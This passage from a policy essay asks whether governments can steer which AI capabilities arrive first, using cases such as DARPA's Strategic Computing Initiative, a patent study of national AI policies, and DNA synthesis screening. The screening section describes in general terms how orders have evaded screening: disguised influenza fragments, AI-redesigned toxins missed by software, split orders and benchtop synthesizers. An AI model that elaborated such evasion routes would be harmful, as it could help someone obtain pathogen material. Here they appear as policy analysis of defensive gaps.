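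The timetable failed because nobody knew how to meet it. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, worked in narrow fields but broke down in unfamiliar situations. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at low speed but never came close to crossing a battlefield on its own. DARPA eventually moved much of its effort to parallel computing, which did make progress.

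Both programmes trained researchers and advanced computer hardware, which probably sped up some later work, but they had little influence on which AI capabilities came first. The approach that eventually succeeded was neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Carnegie Mellon researchers used one to steer a van in the late 1980s with DARPA's support, but this work was a minor part of the initiative. Neural networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers trained a very successful one on two graphics chips made for video games. Neither government had planned for the video game market to supply AI's hardware.

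Recent evidence is broader but predates today's large language models. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, examines what happened to AI inventors after their governments adopted "mission-oriented" policies, which support ambitious research towards a stated national goal. Using about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 42 countries between 2006 and 2019, it compares changes in inventors' work after their country adopted its first national AI policy with changes among inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for fixed differences between inventors and for worldwide trends.

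They counted a patent as novel if no closely similar patent was filed in the same year. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no later citations, but also about 12% more likely to be among the most-cited 10%.

After a country adopted its policy, the share of its inventors' patents that were novel rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11%. The number of novel patents rose by 3.4%, while the total number fell by about 9% relative to the comparison countries. These figures imply that of every 100 patents, about 25 were novel to begin with. Those rose to about 26, while the other 75 fell to about 65. Inventors seem to have given up a good deal of routine work for a small increase in novel work.

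The decline was relative, since patenting kept rising in both groups of countries. Average citations per patent were also 30% lower after the policies than expected from the comparison. Productivity began to recover after about three years, and by the eighth year the policies were associated with more patents in the top 1% by citations, though the total number of patents had still not caught up.

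Liu and colleagues found no significant decline in non-AI patents, so a general slump is unlikely to be the cause. When they assigned adoption dates to countries at random, only about 3% of the trials produced a fall as strong as the real one. Countries with larger increases in novelty tended to have larger falls in output (a correlation of −0.41), but in some European countries both fell. The paper is inconsistent about whether it covers 120 or 188 policies, but the main comparison uses only the date of each country's first policy, which makes the inconsistency less important.

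It is less clear how well governments chose their projects. An earlier draft, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, put more weight on officials' inability to identify the best ideas. It found that public funding often missed the projects that later had the greatest impact. The newer version presents failed projects mainly as a consequence of attempting breakthroughs. Both could be true, and citations alone cannot show whether a project failed because officials chose badly or because they were unlucky.

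The finding matters for the order of capabilities because it shows that public policy can change what AI researchers attempt. But the change was small, and a novel patent might protect people, endanger them or do neither. A programme that takes three to eight years to become productive is also too slow to protect people from an AI capability due next year.

### Screening DNA orders

In biology, a government can control what people need to produce something an AI model helped design, without regulating the model. An AI system might help someone design a dangerous virus, but the design is harmless until someone makes the virus. The easiest way to get the genetic material is usually to order it from a company that makes DNA from a sequence the customer sends.

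To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. The company might send a vaccine laboratory a fragment of a dangerous virus that it should not send to an unknown buyer with a residential address.

IFP favours this kind of control because it considers parts of biology "offense-dominant" and thinks people would deploy defences too slowly for the worst pandemics. If infections double every three days and nobody responds effectively, one case becomes about a million in 60 days. Covid vaccines took nine months even with almost unlimited money. Fitting most public buildings with far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light can disinfect the air in occupied rooms, would take years.

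Screening delays when someone can use AI models' knowledge of biology to cause harm, though it does not change when the models learn it. This shortens the exposure period just as delaying the capability would. Screening also works regardless of which model produced the design, so it would still help if one developer removed hazardous biology from its training data and another did not.

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. Several large suppliers formed an international consortium in 2009 and agreed on common standards, and the American health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. Some screening would therefore exist without government action. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and the most dangerous customers will look for a company that doesn't screen.

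American rules have relied on the government's power as a buyer. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The minimum sequence length covered was to fall from 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, to 50 in October 2026. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for screening and customer checks. A 2023 bill that would have covered every American supplier did not pass.

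This approach does not cover private buyers without federal grants, nor does it cover many foreign suppliers. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make short pieces of DNA themselves. A customer can split a sequence among several companies so that none of them sees the whole.

Tests have confirmed the gaps. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise their sequences. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to remain toxic. The team never made the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

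Even good screening works poorly if suppliers don't share what they find. Suppose 95% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches 95% of dangerous orders. A single order then has about a 10% chance of getting through. If a refusal has no consequences, someone who tries ten suppliers has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal led every other supplier to block the buyer, the chance would stay near 10%.

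IFP has asked for proposals for a clearinghouse. In rough outline, DNA companies, equipment sellers and AI developers would report suspicious behaviour to a nonprofit, which would combine weak signals and pass the serious ones to the authorities. This could catch someone whose chatbot questions and DNA order each looked only slightly odd. The clearinghouse would also hold sensitive records about many innocent scientists, which a careless or hostile government could misuse.

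### What the successful cases had in common

The successes share some conditions that the failures lacked. The table is necessarily rough, because these programmes had different aims.

| Case | Clear target | Few suppliers | Known technical route | Committed buyer or funder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Yes | A few centres did most of the work | Mostly | Yes | Finished early, with free data |
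| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vaccines within a year |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes | Yes | Yes, which made denial harder | Not applicable | Slower spread than forecast |
| Encryption controls | Yes | No | Yes, which made denial harder | Not applicable | Weaker protection for ordinary users |
| Fifth Generation project | Vague | Yes | No | A funder but few customers | Little commercial use |
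| Strategic Computing Initiative | Three ambitious goals | Yes | No | Yes | Missed its main goals |
| DNA synthesis screening | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | Partly, through federal grants | Useful but with large gaps |

A committed buyer is not enough. The American military was willing to pay for everything the Strategic Computing Initiative promised, and it still did not get a vehicle that could cross a battlefield. When a government wants to speed up a capability, a known technical route seems to matter most. A known route also makes a capability harder to hold back, and for that purpose the number of suppliers matters more. The United States could put pressure on the few governments that sold nuclear equipment, but not on everyone who could write encryption software.

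Seven cases chosen partly because they are famous cannot establish a rule. IFP selected three of them to support its argument, and lesser-known programmes might have met every condition and still failed. The conditions are also easier to recognise in hindsight. In 1983, for example, many experts believed that expert systems were a known route to machine intelligence.

The conditions still help compare current proposals. The Genesis Mission has funding and many capable partners, but MeriTalk reports that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define its success by any single outcome. That leaves room for surprising discoveries, but it will make the programme hard to judge and unlikely to put any particular capability first.

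The Great Refactor is closer to the successful cases. Its target is specific, since people can list the programs that need rewriting and test the results. The method is partly known, although Intel says no tool can yet translate all C code into safe Rust by fixed rules. The project mainly lacks a buyer who will pay for the finished code and help hospitals and power companies install it. A government could be that buyer without knowing which AI capability will arrive next.
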